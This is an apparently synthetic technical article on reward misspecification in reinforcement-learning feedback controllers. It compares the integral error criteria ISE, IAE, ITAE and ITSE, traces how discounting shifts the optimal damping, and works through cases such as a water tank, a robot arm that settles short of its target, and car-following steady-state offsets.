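# Reward gaming in controllers trained on a single performance criterion

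## How controllers are judged and how they learn from reward

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target, and adjusts an input to close the gap. A thermostat does this for temperature, and cruise control does it for speed. Engineers judge a controller on several criteria at once: how quickly it responds, how far it overshoots, whether it ends up on target, and how hard it drives the machinery.

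Reinforcement learning methods improve a program's behaviour by trial and error to raise a single numerical score, the reward. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have used these methods to build or tune feedback controllers. Often the reward measures only the gap between target and measurement, so a learned controller can score well but do badly on a criterion the reward leaves out. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is the usual name for a higher score that comes with worse results on what the designer wanted.

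### A water tank and its controller

Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, worked with a small laboratory rig that has two tanks, one above the other. A pump lifts water into the upper tank, and the water runs through a hole into the lower tank and then out through a second hole. The task is to hold the water in the lower tank at a chosen level by changing the pump voltage. In a companion paper, *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), the same group gives the voltage range as 0 to 10 V and notes that the level sensors are noisy.

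The two tanks are the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on. The pump is the actuator. The tracking error e(t) is the target level minus the actual level at time t, and the controller turns it into a voltage. In most industrial loops a PID controller does that job, using the formula

u(t) = kP·e(t) + kI·∫e(τ)dτ + kD·de(t)/dt

where u is the voltage and the integral runs from the start to time t. The three gains kP, kI and kD are the numbers an engineer tunes. The first term pushes in proportion to the present error. On its own it leaves the level short, because a pump that receives a voltage proportional to the error stops when the error is zero. If holding the level takes 5 V and the gain is 5 V per centimetre, the water settles about 1 cm too low. The integral term cures this by accumulating past error until the pump has the voltage it needs. The derivative term reacts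 to how fast the error is changing, and can ease the pump off as the level nears the target. A PI controller drops the derivative. In a computer the integral becomes a running sum and the derivative a difference between successive errors.

In 2002, Desborough and Miller surveyed more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper and found that 97% of the regulatory ones used PID. Åström and Murray still quote this figure in *Feedback Systems* (2020). The survey is old, but *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) also starts from the observation that PID closes most loops in practice.

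### Reading one step response

The standard test of a controller is a sudden change of target. For example, the water level may be at 10 cm when the operator changes the target to 20 cm. The step response is the record of the level from that moment on.

Real tanks are not quite linear, so for exact numbers it helps to suppose that the tank and its controller together behave like the standard second-order system, in which the level y and the target r, both measured from the starting level, obey

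y″ + 2ζω·y′ + ω²·y = ω²·r

The natural frequency ω sets the speed of the response, so doubling it halves the time taken to reach any point in the response. The damping ratio ζ sets the shape. Low values give a fast, oscillating response, and values of 1 or above give no overshoot. With ω = 0.05 radians per second and ζ = 0.5, the level first reaches the 20 cm target after 48 seconds, peaks at 21.6 cm at 73 seconds, falls slightly below the target, and then settles.

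Overshoot is the distance past the target as a percentage of the step, here 1.6 cm out of 10 cm, or 16%. It matters because too much of it can make a tank overflow. For a second-order system, overshoot depends only on the damping ratio ζ, according to the formula 100·exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) in the PID e-book from Calerga. Some textbooks measure overshoot from the final level instead of the target, which gives the same value only if the final level equals the target.

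Rise time measures how soon the response reaches its new level. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, measures it from 0 to 100% of the final value, which gives 48 seconds here. Lanari, in *Response characteristics*, measures it from 10% to 90%, which gives 33 seconds. A response without overshoot approaches its final value but never reaches it in finite time, so Sarhadi's definition can't be applied to it.

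Settling time is the time after which the level stays inside a narrow band around its final value. It matters when the next operation must wait for the level to stop moving. Sources commonly use a band of 5% or 2%, and *Design Criteria*, a set of course notes, also allows 1%. In the example, the settling time is 106 seconds with the 5% band and 162 seconds with the 2% band, because the level dips below the target just far enough to leave the narrower band.

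Steady-state error is the gap that remains between the water level and its target once the level has stopped changing. The idealised response has none. The proportional controller that stopped 1 cm short has a steady-state error of 1 cm.

Control effort shows in a second trace, the pump voltage, and not in the level. Sarhadi proposes three measures of it: the integral of the absolute control signal, the integral of its absolute rate of change, and its peak. The first represents energy. The other two matter because every actuator is limited in how much it can deliver and how quickly it can change, and the plant never receives a command beyond those limits. Sarhadi links neglect of such limits to aircraft crashes and the Chernobyl disaster. He also wants robustness tested, meaning how much the plant can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. A single step response gives little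 information about that.

The criteria pull against each other. The same loop with four damping ratios, and ω unchanged, gives these figures:

| Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot | Rise time, 10–90% | Rise time, 0–100% | Settling time, 5% band | Settling time, 2% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 25 s | 38 s | 216 s | 282 s |
| 0.5 | 16% | 33 s | 48 s | 106 s | 162 s |
| 0.7 | 4.6% | 43 s | 66 s | 58 s | 120 s |
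| 1.0 | none | 67 s | never | 95 s | 117 s |

Throughout the table, faster rise comes with more overshoot. Settling time follows a less regular pattern. With the 5% band, ζ = 0.7 settles far sooner than ζ = 1, because its overshoot is small enough to stay within the band. With the 2% band, ζ = 1 settles slightly sooner. Which of the two settles faster therefore depends on the band chosen.

### Learning in the same loop

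Now let a learning program choose the pump voltage. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues used, time runs in steps of 2 seconds. At each step the program receives an observation: the two water levels, the target, and the running sum of past errors. It answers with an action, a voltage. The rule that maps observation to action is the policy, here a neural network whose weights training adjusts. The plant responds, and the training software computes a reward from the result. In this case the reward is

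−(level − target)²

which is zero on target and increasingly negative away from it.

One reward covers one step, and what the learner maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over a trial with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.995 and ran trials of 200 steps, a little under seven minutes of tank time. With that γ, the same error lowers the return half as much if it comes 138 steps, or about four and a half minutes, later. Training consists of many such trials with different targets. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher returns. Control engineers tend to reverse the sign and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues,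 2025) has the policy minimise an expected sum of costs, such as target error or energy use.

Zhang and colleagues say that an ordinary PID controller could handle this tank. They chose the tank because standard learning algorithms struggle even with a problem this simple. To address steady-state error, they gave the policy the running sum of errors, so that it could do what the integral term does in a PID controller. When trained on a single simulated tank, the policy did not learn to use the sum, because it could track the level accurately without it and using it earned no extra reward. As a result, the policy could not correct the steady-state error on a tank with different parameters. Training across many simulated tanks with varied parameters fixed the problem.

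### Replacing the controller or setting its gains

The tank policy replaces the controller entirely and can set any voltage between 0 and 10 V at every step. Many projects use a more cautious design that keeps a PI or PID controller in the loop and lets the policy set only the controller's gains.

*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) provides a clear example. The plant is a simulated second-order process with a 10-second delay. The policy's action is a set of PID parameters, which stays fixed for a step test of 200 one-second steps. The learner receives a reward only after the test ends, equal to the negative sum of the squared errors over the whole test. The learner treats both the PID controller and the plant as its environment.

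One reason to hold the gains fixed during a step response is a known hazard of switching between controllers, which can make a loop unstable even if each controller keeps it stable on its own. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) give this reason in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers*, where they also update the gains once per step response. Lakhani and colleagues add that if the gains change at every moment, it becomes hard to tell which gains were responsible for the overshoot. By contrast, in *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026), the policy issues new PID gains at every time step, within fixed bounds, for one controller that steers and another that sets the speed.

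*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating and ventilation, lists two uses for a learner besides gain tuning and direct replacement. The learner can be combined with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the plant, or it can act as a supervisor that chooses the targets and leaves the tracking to the controllers below. Tuning and replacing are also less distinct than they seem. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues show that a digital PID controller is exactly a small recurrent neural network with fixed memory and three trainable weights, so a larger network can contain a PID controller and add to it.

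Although the reward measures the same thing in both arrangements, the difference affects what a learner can do with a badly chosen reward. A gain tuner searches over three numbers, so every candidate is a PID controller that an engineer can inspect. A policy that replaces the controller can produce any voltage pattern its network can represent, including patterns that no PID controller would generate.

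### Several criteria, one number

The problem already appears with the negative sum of squared errors. When errors are measured in centimetres every 2 seconds, without discounting, the four responses in the table have returns of about −1,300 for ζ = 0.25, −1,050 for ζ = 0.5, −1,107 for ζ = 0.7 and −1,300 for ζ = 1.

Of the four responses, ζ = 0.5 scores best, although ζ = 0.7 overshoots less than a third as far and settles sooner on either band. The faster rise at ζ = 0.5 reduces the large errors at the start. The first and last responses get the same score, even though one sends the water 4.4 cm past the target and takes almost five minutes to settle, while the other never passes the target. The return penalises a level one centimetre too high exactly as much as a level one centimetre too low, wherever the rim of the tank is. It also leaves out pump voltage. Because the upper tank smooths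 the flow, rapid switching of the pump hardly changes the level in the lower tank and so barely affects the return.

Lakhani and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they mapped which PID parameters made their loop unstable. A large total error did not prove instability, since a sluggish controller produces one too, so they counted a setting as unstable only if the error exceeded a threshold and the response also overshot. Their reward used only the squared error. They remark, however, that a reward could easily combine criteria summed over the whole trajectory with criteria read at single points, such as overshoot and settling time, and could also include the size of the control signal.

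A trained policy can also show the effect. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their tank policy under the same squared-error reward, one trained from scratch and the other started from an untuned proportional controller. Across 500 simulated tanks, the second version tracked the targets better but also overshot more. They attributed this to the objective, because the policy acted more aggressively before the level reached the target in order to minimise the overall tracking error. On the real tank, however, the second version had smaller overshoots and oscillations than the first.

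## What each integral error measure favours

Zhang and colleagues blamed a squared-error reward for the extra overshoot of their tank policy in simulation. Since the 1950s, control engineers have commonly used four measures to turn an error trace into a number, including the integral of squared error. For a second-order step response, each measure is lowest at a different damping ratio.

### Four ways to add up the error

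All four measures integrate some function of the tracking error e(t), from the moment the target jumps (t = 0) to the end of the test:

IAE = ∫|e(t)| dt

ISE = ∫e(t)² dt

ITAE = ∫t·|e(t)| dt

ITSE = ∫t·e(t)² dt

Lower values are better. The absolute value and the square both stop errors above the target from cancelling errors below it, but the square gives large errors more weight. An error of 10 cm counts ten times as much as an error of 1 cm in IAE and a hundred times as much in ISE. The error is largest just after the jump, so ISE mostly measures how fast the output closes the initial gap. Multiplying by t instead gives the error at the moment of the jump no weight, and gives a lingering error more weight the longer it lasts. *The ITAE Performance Criterion for Optimizing the Transient Response*, a section of the textbook *Modern Control System Theory and Design*, justifies this weighting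 on the grounds that the large initial error is unavoidable but a long transient is not.

To put numbers on this, take the second-order system of the previous section with natural frequency 1 and a target step of size 1. The error then starts at 1, with zero slope, and obeys

e″ + 2ζe′ + e = 0

(For the tank, one unit of time is 20 seconds.) With ζ = 0.5, the output first reaches the target at t = 2.4, when 96% of the final ISE has accumulated. The 16% overshoot and later oscillation add the remaining 4%. The share that accumulates before the first crossing is 77% for ITSE, 76% for IAE and only 35% for ITAE.

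The measures differ even more in how they treat steady-state error. Suppose an error of 0.1, such as the proportional controller's 1 cm shortfall on a 10 cm step, lasts for a whole trial of length 20 (400 seconds for the tank). It adds 0.2 to ISE and 20 to ITAE. A good complete response has an ISE of about 1 and an ITAE of about 2, so the offset alone is about a fifth of a good ISE but about ten times a good ITAE. Sarhadi also notes that ITAE puts more weight on steady-state error, and prefers ITAE for step tests but finds ISE suitable for a wider range of targets, including sine waves. Lawrence and colleagues point out that IAE and ISE are useful only if the test runs until the response has reached steady state.

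### Where the measures came from

One early proposal was to integrate the signed error e(t), which gives a quantity known as the control area. Graham and Lathrop (1953), in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, attribute it to Oldenbourg and Sartorius and to Nims. For the second-order system, the control area equals 2ζ. Overshoot contributes negatively, so less damping always gives a better score, and the best score occurs at ζ = 0, where the output oscillates indefinitely. Graham and Lathrop considered this sufficient reason to discard the measure. Nims's time-weighted version failed in the same way.

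ISE goes back to Hall's MIT doctoral thesis, *The analysis and synthesis of linear servomechanisms* (1943). A servomechanism is a feedback system that makes a mechanical output follow a command. According to Clark (1961), in *Integral of the error squared as a performance index*, Hall proposed ISE as an indirect measure of the speed of response because it was more simply related to the system's parameters than speed was. Since ISE was meant to stand in for speed, it's not surprising that it measures the other criteria poorly.

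Graham and Lathrop wanted a single figure of merit that would take in all or most characteristics of a response. It had to be easy to apply, reliable across a whole class of systems, and selective enough to separate good systems from slightly worse ones. They tried eight integrals on an analog computer, an electronic circuit that imitates the equations. On the second-order system, they found that ISE was lowest at ζ = 0.5, while IAE and ITAE were lowest at about 0.7. ITAE distinguished most sharply between neighbouring damping ratios, and they recommended it. In a follow-up, *The influence of time scale and gain on criteria for servomechanism performance* (1954), they noted that the "best" response can mean the fastest, the one with the least overshoot, or the one with the least tendency to keep oscillating.

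ITSE was among the eight. Graham and Lathrop thought it promising but dropped it because it was awkward to handle on paper and on their machine. A year later, Westcott (1954), in *The minimum-moment-of-error-squared criterion*, supplied ready-made formulas for it. He argued that it should replace ISE because, although ISE is mathematically convenient, systems designed by it do not give the best results in practice.

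Lehoczky reported in 1966 that engineers used squared criteria most often because they were the simplest to compute. That reason no longer applies, since the code that accompanies Cao's *Learning PID Tuning III* tunes a PID controller to whichever of the four measures the user picks.

### The second-order response worked through

ISE has an exact formula here, and two integrations produce it. First multiply the error equation by e′ and integrate over all time. The quantity (e′² + e²)/2 starts at 1/2, ends at zero, and falls at the rate 2ζe′², which gives

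∫e′² dt = 1/(4ζ)

Then multiply the original equation by e and integrate by parts:

−∫e′² dt − ζ + ∫e² dt = 0

Together these give

ISE = ζ + 1/(4ζ)

The ζ term grows with damping and reflects a slow approach. The other term is the integral of the squared speed, which grows as damping approaches zero and the output keeps oscillating. The two terms are equal at ζ = 0.5, where their sum, the ISE, reaches its minimum of 1 and the overshoot is 16.3%.

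For ITSE the same steps work with an extra factor of t. Multiplying by t·e′ gives ∫t·e′² dt = 1/4 + 1/(8ζ²), and multiplying by t·e then gives

ITSE = ζ² + 1/(8ζ²)

Its minimum is at ζ⁴ = 1/8, or ζ ≈ 0.595, with 9.8% overshoot.

The absolute value makes IAE messier, because the integral has to be split wherever the output crosses the target. Adding up the pieces for ζ below 1 gives

IAE = 2ζ + 2·exp(−ζt₁)/(1 − M)

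where t₁ is the time of the first crossing and M is the overshoot as a fraction. A numerical search puts the minimum at ζ ≈ 0.662. The same procedure for ITAE gives ζ ≈ 0.752.

| Measure minimised | Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot | Rise time, 0–100% | Settling time, 2% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISE | 0.500 | 16.3% | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| ITSE | 0.595 | 9.8% | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| IAE | 0.662 | 6.2% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
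| ITAE | 0.752 | 2.8% | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| ITAE, Graham and Lathrop's value | 0.700 | 4.6% | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Overshoot at the optimum varies almost sixfold with the choice of measure. Dropping the square from ISE or adding a time weight moves the optimum towards more damping and a slower rise, and doing both moves it furthest. These figures assume that late errors are not discounted and that the natural frequency is fixed. The frequency has to be fixed because a response that is faster throughout lowers all four measures.

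Graham and Lathrop's damping ratio of ζ = 0.7 for minimum ITAE became the textbook value. Cao notes in *The Optimal ITAE Transfer Function for Step Input* that their table came from an analog computer, that several researchers have since questioned whether its entries are optimal, and that the entries can be recalculated with digital optimisation. The disagreement is harmless for the second-order system. Graham and Lathrop's chart gives an ITAE of 2.0 at ζ = 0.7, where the exact value is 1.99. The true minimum is 1.95, and they could easily have missed a 2% difference on their equipment.

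None of the five rows would look absurd to an engineer. *What Is the Best Damping Ratio to Use?*, from the same textbook as the ITAE section, gives 0.4 to 0.7 as the usual range for general applications and calls the final choice subjective. Overshoot falls from 25% to 5% across that range, which is a large difference to leave to personal judgment if the tank can overflow.

### Large differences that barely move the score

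Replacing ζ by 1/(4ζ) swaps the two terms in the formula for ISE, so any two damping ratios whose product is 1/4 have the same ISE. For example, ζ = 0.4 and ζ = 0.625 both give an ISE of 1.025. At ζ = 0.4, the response overshoots by 25.4% and settles to within 2% at t = 8.4, while at ζ = 0.625 it overshoots by 8.1% and settles at t = 6.0. Training on ISE alone would not favour the second response, however long it continued.

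The tie between ζ = 0.25 and ζ = 1 in the tank's returns has the same cause, since ISE is 1.25 for both.

ITAE separates the pair at ζ = 0.4 and ζ = 0.625, with values of 4.30 and 2.18. ITSE separates them too, but it has ties of its own. It equals 0.75 at both ζ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.707, although the overshoots are 16.3% and 4.3%. Any measure that rises on both sides of a minimum will have such pairs, but how far apart the two damping ratios are depends on the measure.

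The flatness of ISE around its minimum is perhaps more of a worry than exact ties. Going from ζ = 0.7 to ζ = 0.5 lowers ISE from 1.057 to 1, an improvement of about 5%, but raises overshoot from 4.6% to 16.3%. Minimising ISE will always lead to that change, though a designer who looked at both traces would probably keep ζ = 0.7. Every damping ratio between 0.365 and 0.685 has an ISE within 5% of the minimum, and across that range the overshoot falls from 29% to 5%. The corresponding range for ITAE is about 0.67 to 0.83, with overshoots from 6% to 1%. This sharper minimum is what Graham and Lathrop meant by selectivity, and it is the best argument for ITAE on this system.

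Even ITAE barely reflects a requirement on settling time. At ζ = 0.75 the overshoot is 2.8%, so the output leaves the 2% band as it passes the target and does not return for good until t = 5.7. At ζ = 0.78 the overshoot is just under 2%, so the output stays in the band once it enters, and the settling time drops to 3.6. Yet ITAE is about half a percent worse at 0.78. The fault arguably lies with settling time, which jumps when the response changes only slightly. Graham and Lathrop had a similar reservation about the 5% version, which exaggerates the difference between damping ratios just below and just above its optimum. But the jump still matters to anyone who has to meet a 2% specification.

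### Other plants and other inputs

The results so far, including the order ISE, ITSE, IAE, ITAE from most overshoot to least, are for one equation and a jump in the target. Several changes to this set-up alter the optima, and some eliminate them.

When a PI controller with integral gain 1 and proportional gain 2ζ drives a plant that simply accumulates its input, like a tank with a closed drain, the error obeys the same differential equation as before. However, it no longer starts with zero slope, because the proportional term reacts to the jump at once. ISE is now 1/(4ζ), which keeps falling as damping increases and has no minimum. Graham and Lathrop found the same for IAE and ITAE on this kind of loop, and chose ζ = 1.6 by hand because further improvement beyond it was negligible. The familiar link between damping and overshoot also fails, since this loop overshoots by 13.5% even with ζ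 = 1.

A third-order system is harder on ISE. Graham and Lathrop tested

y‴ + b·y″ + c·y′ + y = r

and concluded that ISE and IAE fail to pick out good values of b and c, while ITAE has a clear minimum at b = 1.75 and c = 2.15. An exact calculation for ISE bears them out. It gives

ISE = (b² − c + bc²) / (2(bc − 1))

with a minimum of 1.5 at b = 1 and c = 2. The response there overshoots by only 7%, then drops to 16% below the target, and goes on ringing until t = 13.5 before it stays within 2%. With Graham and Lathrop's ITAE values the output overshoots by about 2% and then settles. Its ISE is 1.63, so an 8% saving in ISE buys a great deal of ringing. The small first overshoot is worth noticing too, because a designer who checked only that figure would pass the worse controller.

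Minimising ITAE does not guarantee low overshoot in higher-order systems either. Graham and Lathrop carried their tables up to eighth order, hoping to find a regular pattern they could extend, but found none. For loops that must also follow a steadily moving target without lag, they reported that the ITAE-optimal responses had large overshoots and rapid accelerations, and they offered a slower, better damped set of coefficients as a possible compromise. The low overshoot in the last rows of the table above therefore depends on both ITAE and the standard second-order system.

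Delay pushes ISE further towards overshoot. Suppose that the plant does nothing except delay its input by one time unit, and that the controller only integrates the error, with gain k. Then

ISE = (1 + sin k) / (2k·cos k)

which is lowest where cos k = k, at k ≈ 0.74. The overshoot there is 24%. Cutting the gain by a third, to 0.5, makes ISE 10% worse and brings the overshoot down to 4%. Tuning rules drawn up for other plants don't carry over to this one. The textbook chapter *PID Design* applies a well-known set, published by Ziegler and Nichols in 1942, to a pure delay. The PI version is very slow to remove a disturbance, because its integral gain is about a third of that in a better design, and the PID version is unstable.

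Many industrial loops are rarely given a new target. They hold a fixed one against load disturbances, such as an extra tap opening on the tank. For the accumulating plant under PI control, ISE after a sudden constant disturbance is again 1/(4ζ), and ITSE is 1/4 + 1/(8ζ²), so both keep falling as damping rises. IAE falls until ζ = 1 and then stays constant. Only ITAE still has a definite optimum, at about ζ = 0.84, compared with 0.75 for a target step on the standard system.

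Experience with real tuning rules also indicates that rejecting disturbances and following target changes need different settings. *PID Design* reports that Chien, Hrones and Reswick drew up separate rules for each. For a PI controller that should not overshoot, their proportional gain is 0.6 for disturbances and 0.35 for target changes, in the same units. The Ziegler–Nichols rules, which are meant for disturbances, give too much overshoot when the target changes. A learner trained only on target steps, as the tank policy was, gets no information about handling disturbances.

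The control area is also still used in work on disturbances. When a PI or PID controller has fully cancelled a constant disturbance, its integral term supplies the whole correction, so the integrated error equals the size of that correction divided by the integral gain. Raising the integral gain therefore always improves the score, even if the loop oscillates more. The Cohen–Coon tuning method raises this gain as far as possible, subject to a separate rule that each peak be a quarter the size of the one before. *PID Design* finds that rule too lax because the resulting loops are poorly damped and sensitive to changes in the plant.

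## How the learner's return departs from the criterion

The simplest way to train a learner on an integral error measure is to set the reward at each step to the negative of the quantity the measure sums. The tank policy learned from squared error this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) does the same with a classical quadratic cost, on the grounds that all the controllers it compares then "optimise the same underlying objective". But the classical cost weights errors equally over unlimited time, whereas a learner's return usually discounts later errors and stops when the trial ends. Training may also stop before it finds the best policy. Any of these differences can change the resulting controller.

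### Discounting lowers the best damping ratio

In continuous time, discounting multiplies whatever happens at time t by exp(−at), where a is the discount rate. For the second-order step response with natural frequency 1, a learner that was supposed to minimise ISE therefore minimises

J = ∫exp(−at)·e(t)² dt

The substitution w(t) = exp(−at/2)·e(t) turns J into the plain ISE of w, and the error equation becomes

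w″ + (2ζ + a)·w′ + (1 + aζ + a²/4)·w = 0

where w starts at 1 with slope −a/2. The two integrations that produced the formula for ISE work here too, and give

J = (4ζ² + 3aζ + 1 + a²/2) / (2(2ζ + a)(1 + aζ + a²/4))

With a = 0 this is ζ + 1/(4ζ), as before. Its derivative is zero where (4ζ + a)² = 4, so the best damping ratio is

ζ = 1/2 − a/4

With the weight exp(−0.5t), the best damping ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the overshoot rises from 16.3% to 28.1%. A less damped response reaches the target sooner, which reduces the early errors that count most, and its extra oscillation comes later, when errors count less. Reducing the damping lowers J only slightly, from 0.730 to 0.720.

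For the tank, one unit of time is 20 seconds and the controller acts every 2 seconds, so discount rates convert to discount factors as follows.

| Discount factor γ per 2-second step | Best damping ratio ζ | Overshoot | Settling time, 2% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.500 | 16.3% | 162 s |
| 0.995 | 0.487 | 17.3% | 164 s |
| 0.99 | 0.475 | 18.4% | 165 s |
| 0.951 | 0.375 | 28.1% | 213 s |
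| 0.90 | 0.237 | 46.5% | 332 s |
| 0.819 or lower | 0 | 100% | never |

These figures assume that the learner can choose only the damping ratio and that trials are long enough for the response to settle. At the tank policy's γ of 0.995, discounting adds only one percentage point of overshoot. However, γ applies per step, not per second. If an engineer made the tank controller act every 0.2 seconds and left γ at 0.99, the best overshoot would rise from 18% to 45% with the same plant and reward formula.

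Discounting also counteracts the time weighting in ITSE and ITAE. The combined weight t·exp(−at) rises until t = 1/a and then falls. With a = 0.5 it peaks at t = 2, before the response with ζ = 0.5 first reaches the target. The best damping ratio for ITSE drops from 0.595 to about 0.486, slightly below the value for undiscounted ISE. An engineer who multiplied the reward by time to get a calmer response would therefore lose the extra damping.

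Discounting has an even larger effect on a permanent offset. With the weight exp(−0.5t), the lasting error of 0.1 from the previous section adds at most 0.02 to ISE and 0.4 to ITAE, compared with 0.2 and 20 in an undiscounted trial of length 20. A short trial has a similar effect without discounting, because errors after the trial ends are not counted.

### Why a time-weighted reward needs a clock

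A reward of −t·|e(t)| causes another problem for a policy that acts at every step. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward. The tank policy's observation does not include t, the time since the target changed, so two moments with identical observations can have very different rewards.

The best action depends on how much a later error counts relative to a present one. The overall scale of the rewards has no effect, because multiplying all future rewards by ten leaves the best action the same. One second after the target changes, an error ten seconds in the future counts eleven times as much as a present error, but a hundred seconds after the change it counts only 1.1 times as much. Accepting a bigger error now for a smaller one later is worthwhile early on, but barely so by the hundredth second. So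 the best voltage for the same water level depends on the time, and a policy without access to the time has to use one compromise voltage for both moments.

Adding the elapsed time to the observation solves this, but it makes the controller's behaviour depend on the clock. The controller may respond differently to a disturbance ten seconds after a target change than to the same disturbance five minutes after. Someone also has to decide when the clock restarts in a plant that runs for months.

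A gain tuner that receives one reward per step test, like that of Lakhani and colleagues, avoids both problems. The designer can weight the errors within the test in any way, the learner does not discount between them, and the controller needs no clock because its gains are fixed.

### A robot arm that stops short

Engel and Babuška (2014), in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, gave an early demonstration that a learner with a standard quadratic reward can end up far from its target. They simulated a single-joint robot arm with a weight at the end. The arm started hanging straight down and had to swing up to horizontal and stay there. The policy set the motor voltage, between −10 and +10 V, every 0.02 seconds. For each reward, they ran 50 experiments of 200 trials, with each trial lasting 2 seconds.

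The quadratic reward was

−(5·(angle error)² + 0.1·(angular velocity)²)

with angles in radians. It contained no penalty on voltage, and this was deliberate. Holding the arm horizontal takes about 4 V, so a voltage penalty would have encouraged the arm to hang a little low. Even without one, the arm moved quickly to the neighbourhood of the target and then stayed there with a clear error.

Engel and Babuška then tried two other rewards, one with absolute values in place of both squares and the other with square roots, and kept the weights of 5 and 0.1. To show what each reward emphasises, they scored the same step response, learned under the quadratic reward, with all three rewards. The final column gives the average error over the last 25 samples after training with each reward.

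| Reward | Share of the return from roughly the first ten steps | Mean steady-state error |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | over 90% | 0.1416 (about 8°) |
| Absolute value | about 60% | 0.0452 (about 2.6°) |
| Square root | about 40% | 0.2492 (about 14°) |

Learning was slightly faster with the quadratic reward. Its learning curve rose from 10% to 90% of its final level in 20 seconds of arm time, compared with 60 seconds for the absolute-value reward, though both levelled off after about 140 seconds. Engel and Babuška still judged the absolute-value reward the best overall.

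Their explanation for the offset begins with the velocity penalty. To cover a quarter turn in ten steps, the arm has to average nearly 8 radians per second. A single step at 10 radians per second incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 10² = 10. Resting 0.1416 radians from the target incurs 5 × 0.1416² ≈ 0.1 per step, which takes about a hundred steps, a whole trial, to reach 10. A policy that brakes early and stops short therefore reduces the velocity penalty immediately, while the penalty for missing the target builds up very slowly.

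For almost the entire trial, a policy that stopped short of the target had a higher undiscounted return than one that reached it. It would have fallen behind only after the hundredth step, when the trial was already over. With discounting, it stayed ahead however long the trial lasted, because the total penalty for its lasting error levelled off before it could make up the difference.

The same arithmetic shows why absolute values help. The penalty is now 1 for a step at 10 radians per second and 0.71 for each step at the offset, so after a step or two, stopping short no longer gives a higher return.

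Learning with the square root was unstable, although by this reasoning it should have done best, since the penalty is 1.9 per step for the offset and only 0.3 for the fast movement. Some experiments ended with a negligible error, and others with a large one or with persistent oscillations. Engel and Babuška called the reason unknown. The problem is probably in the learning, because an accurate policy clearly receives a higher reward than an inaccurate one. The square root is infinitely steep at the target and fairly flat far away. The learner approximated values by fitting straight lines to nearby data, and a sharp spike is hard to fit that way. The square root also gives oscillation a smaller penalty than a constant error of the same average size. An error that alternates between 0 and 0.2 has an average square root of 0.22, compared with 0.32 for a constant error of 0.1.

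### The best policy may still reach the target

Engel and Babuška showed that one policy with an offset can outscore another without an offset, but this doesn't mean that the best policy for the quadratic reward has one. A policy could also move fast at first and then cover the last few degrees slowly, since moving slowly adds very little velocity penalty.

A simplified version of the arm makes this precise. Suppose the motor could set the angular velocity directly. The policy with the best discounted return would then move at a speed of k times the remaining error, with

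k = (√(a² + 200) − a)/2

per second, where 200 is four times the ratio of the two weights. This is positive for every discount rate, so the arm always closes the gap, only more slowly if discounting is heavy. The paper gives no value for its discount factor. But even with γ = 0.9 per step, k is about 4.9, and the error after 1.5 seconds would be around 0.001 radians. The learned policies averaged 0.14.

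A later car-following experiment gave a similar result. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) simulated one car following another at a safe distance and, in a second task, a car changing lanes. For car-following, their quadratic reward penalised the spacing error, the commanded acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes. They trained a policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the resulting return. They also numerically computed the optimal trajectory for the same reward.

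| Quadratic reward | Steady-state spacing error | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical optimum | 0.00000045 m | −9.12 |
| Learned policy | 0.27 m | −9.24 |

The optimum for the quadratic reward has practically no offset. The learned policy has an offset of 27 cm, but its return is only 1.3% worse. Even if the offset lasted for all 600 steps of a trial, the penalty would be only 0.065, because the reward divides the error by 15 metres and then squares it. If the reward used absolute values instead, the same offset would add a penalty of about 3.6, out of a total of around 20. The pattern is the same for the lane change, where the learned offset is 2.3 cm and the returns are −3.80 and −3.81.

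In both cases, the learner seems to stop improving because the remaining gain is too small to find, and discounting makes that gain even smaller. Whether an offset that arises this way counts as reward gaming depends on the definition, since the policy with the offset does not score higher than the one without it.

### Adding an integral

Several groups have borrowed the integral term of PID controllers to reduce the steady-state error of learned controllers. Wang and colleagues added such a term to the reward. They had found that a reward based on absolute values reduced the spacing error to 3 mm but caused sharp peaks in the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as jerks. So they kept the quadratic reward and subtracted a penalty on the accumulated absolute error.

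When the penalty accumulated from the start of the trial, training was very slow and sometimes failed to converge. One version of the penalty therefore begins to accumulate only at step 125, after the car has more or less settled. The other multiplies each error by a weight that grows smoothly over the trial. The spacing error fell from 27 cm to 7 mm with the first version and 9 mm with the second, without large peaks in the rate of change of acceleration. In the lane change, the errors fell from 2.3 cm to under 1 mm.

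Both versions weight the reward by time, but the policy's listed inputs are only the spacing error, the speed difference and the acceleration, without the elapsed time or the accumulated error. The method probably works anyway because every trial starts 5 metres and 5 metres per second off target, so the inputs roughly indicate how far the trial has progressed. They would no longer do so if the starting points varied or the target changed several times per trial.

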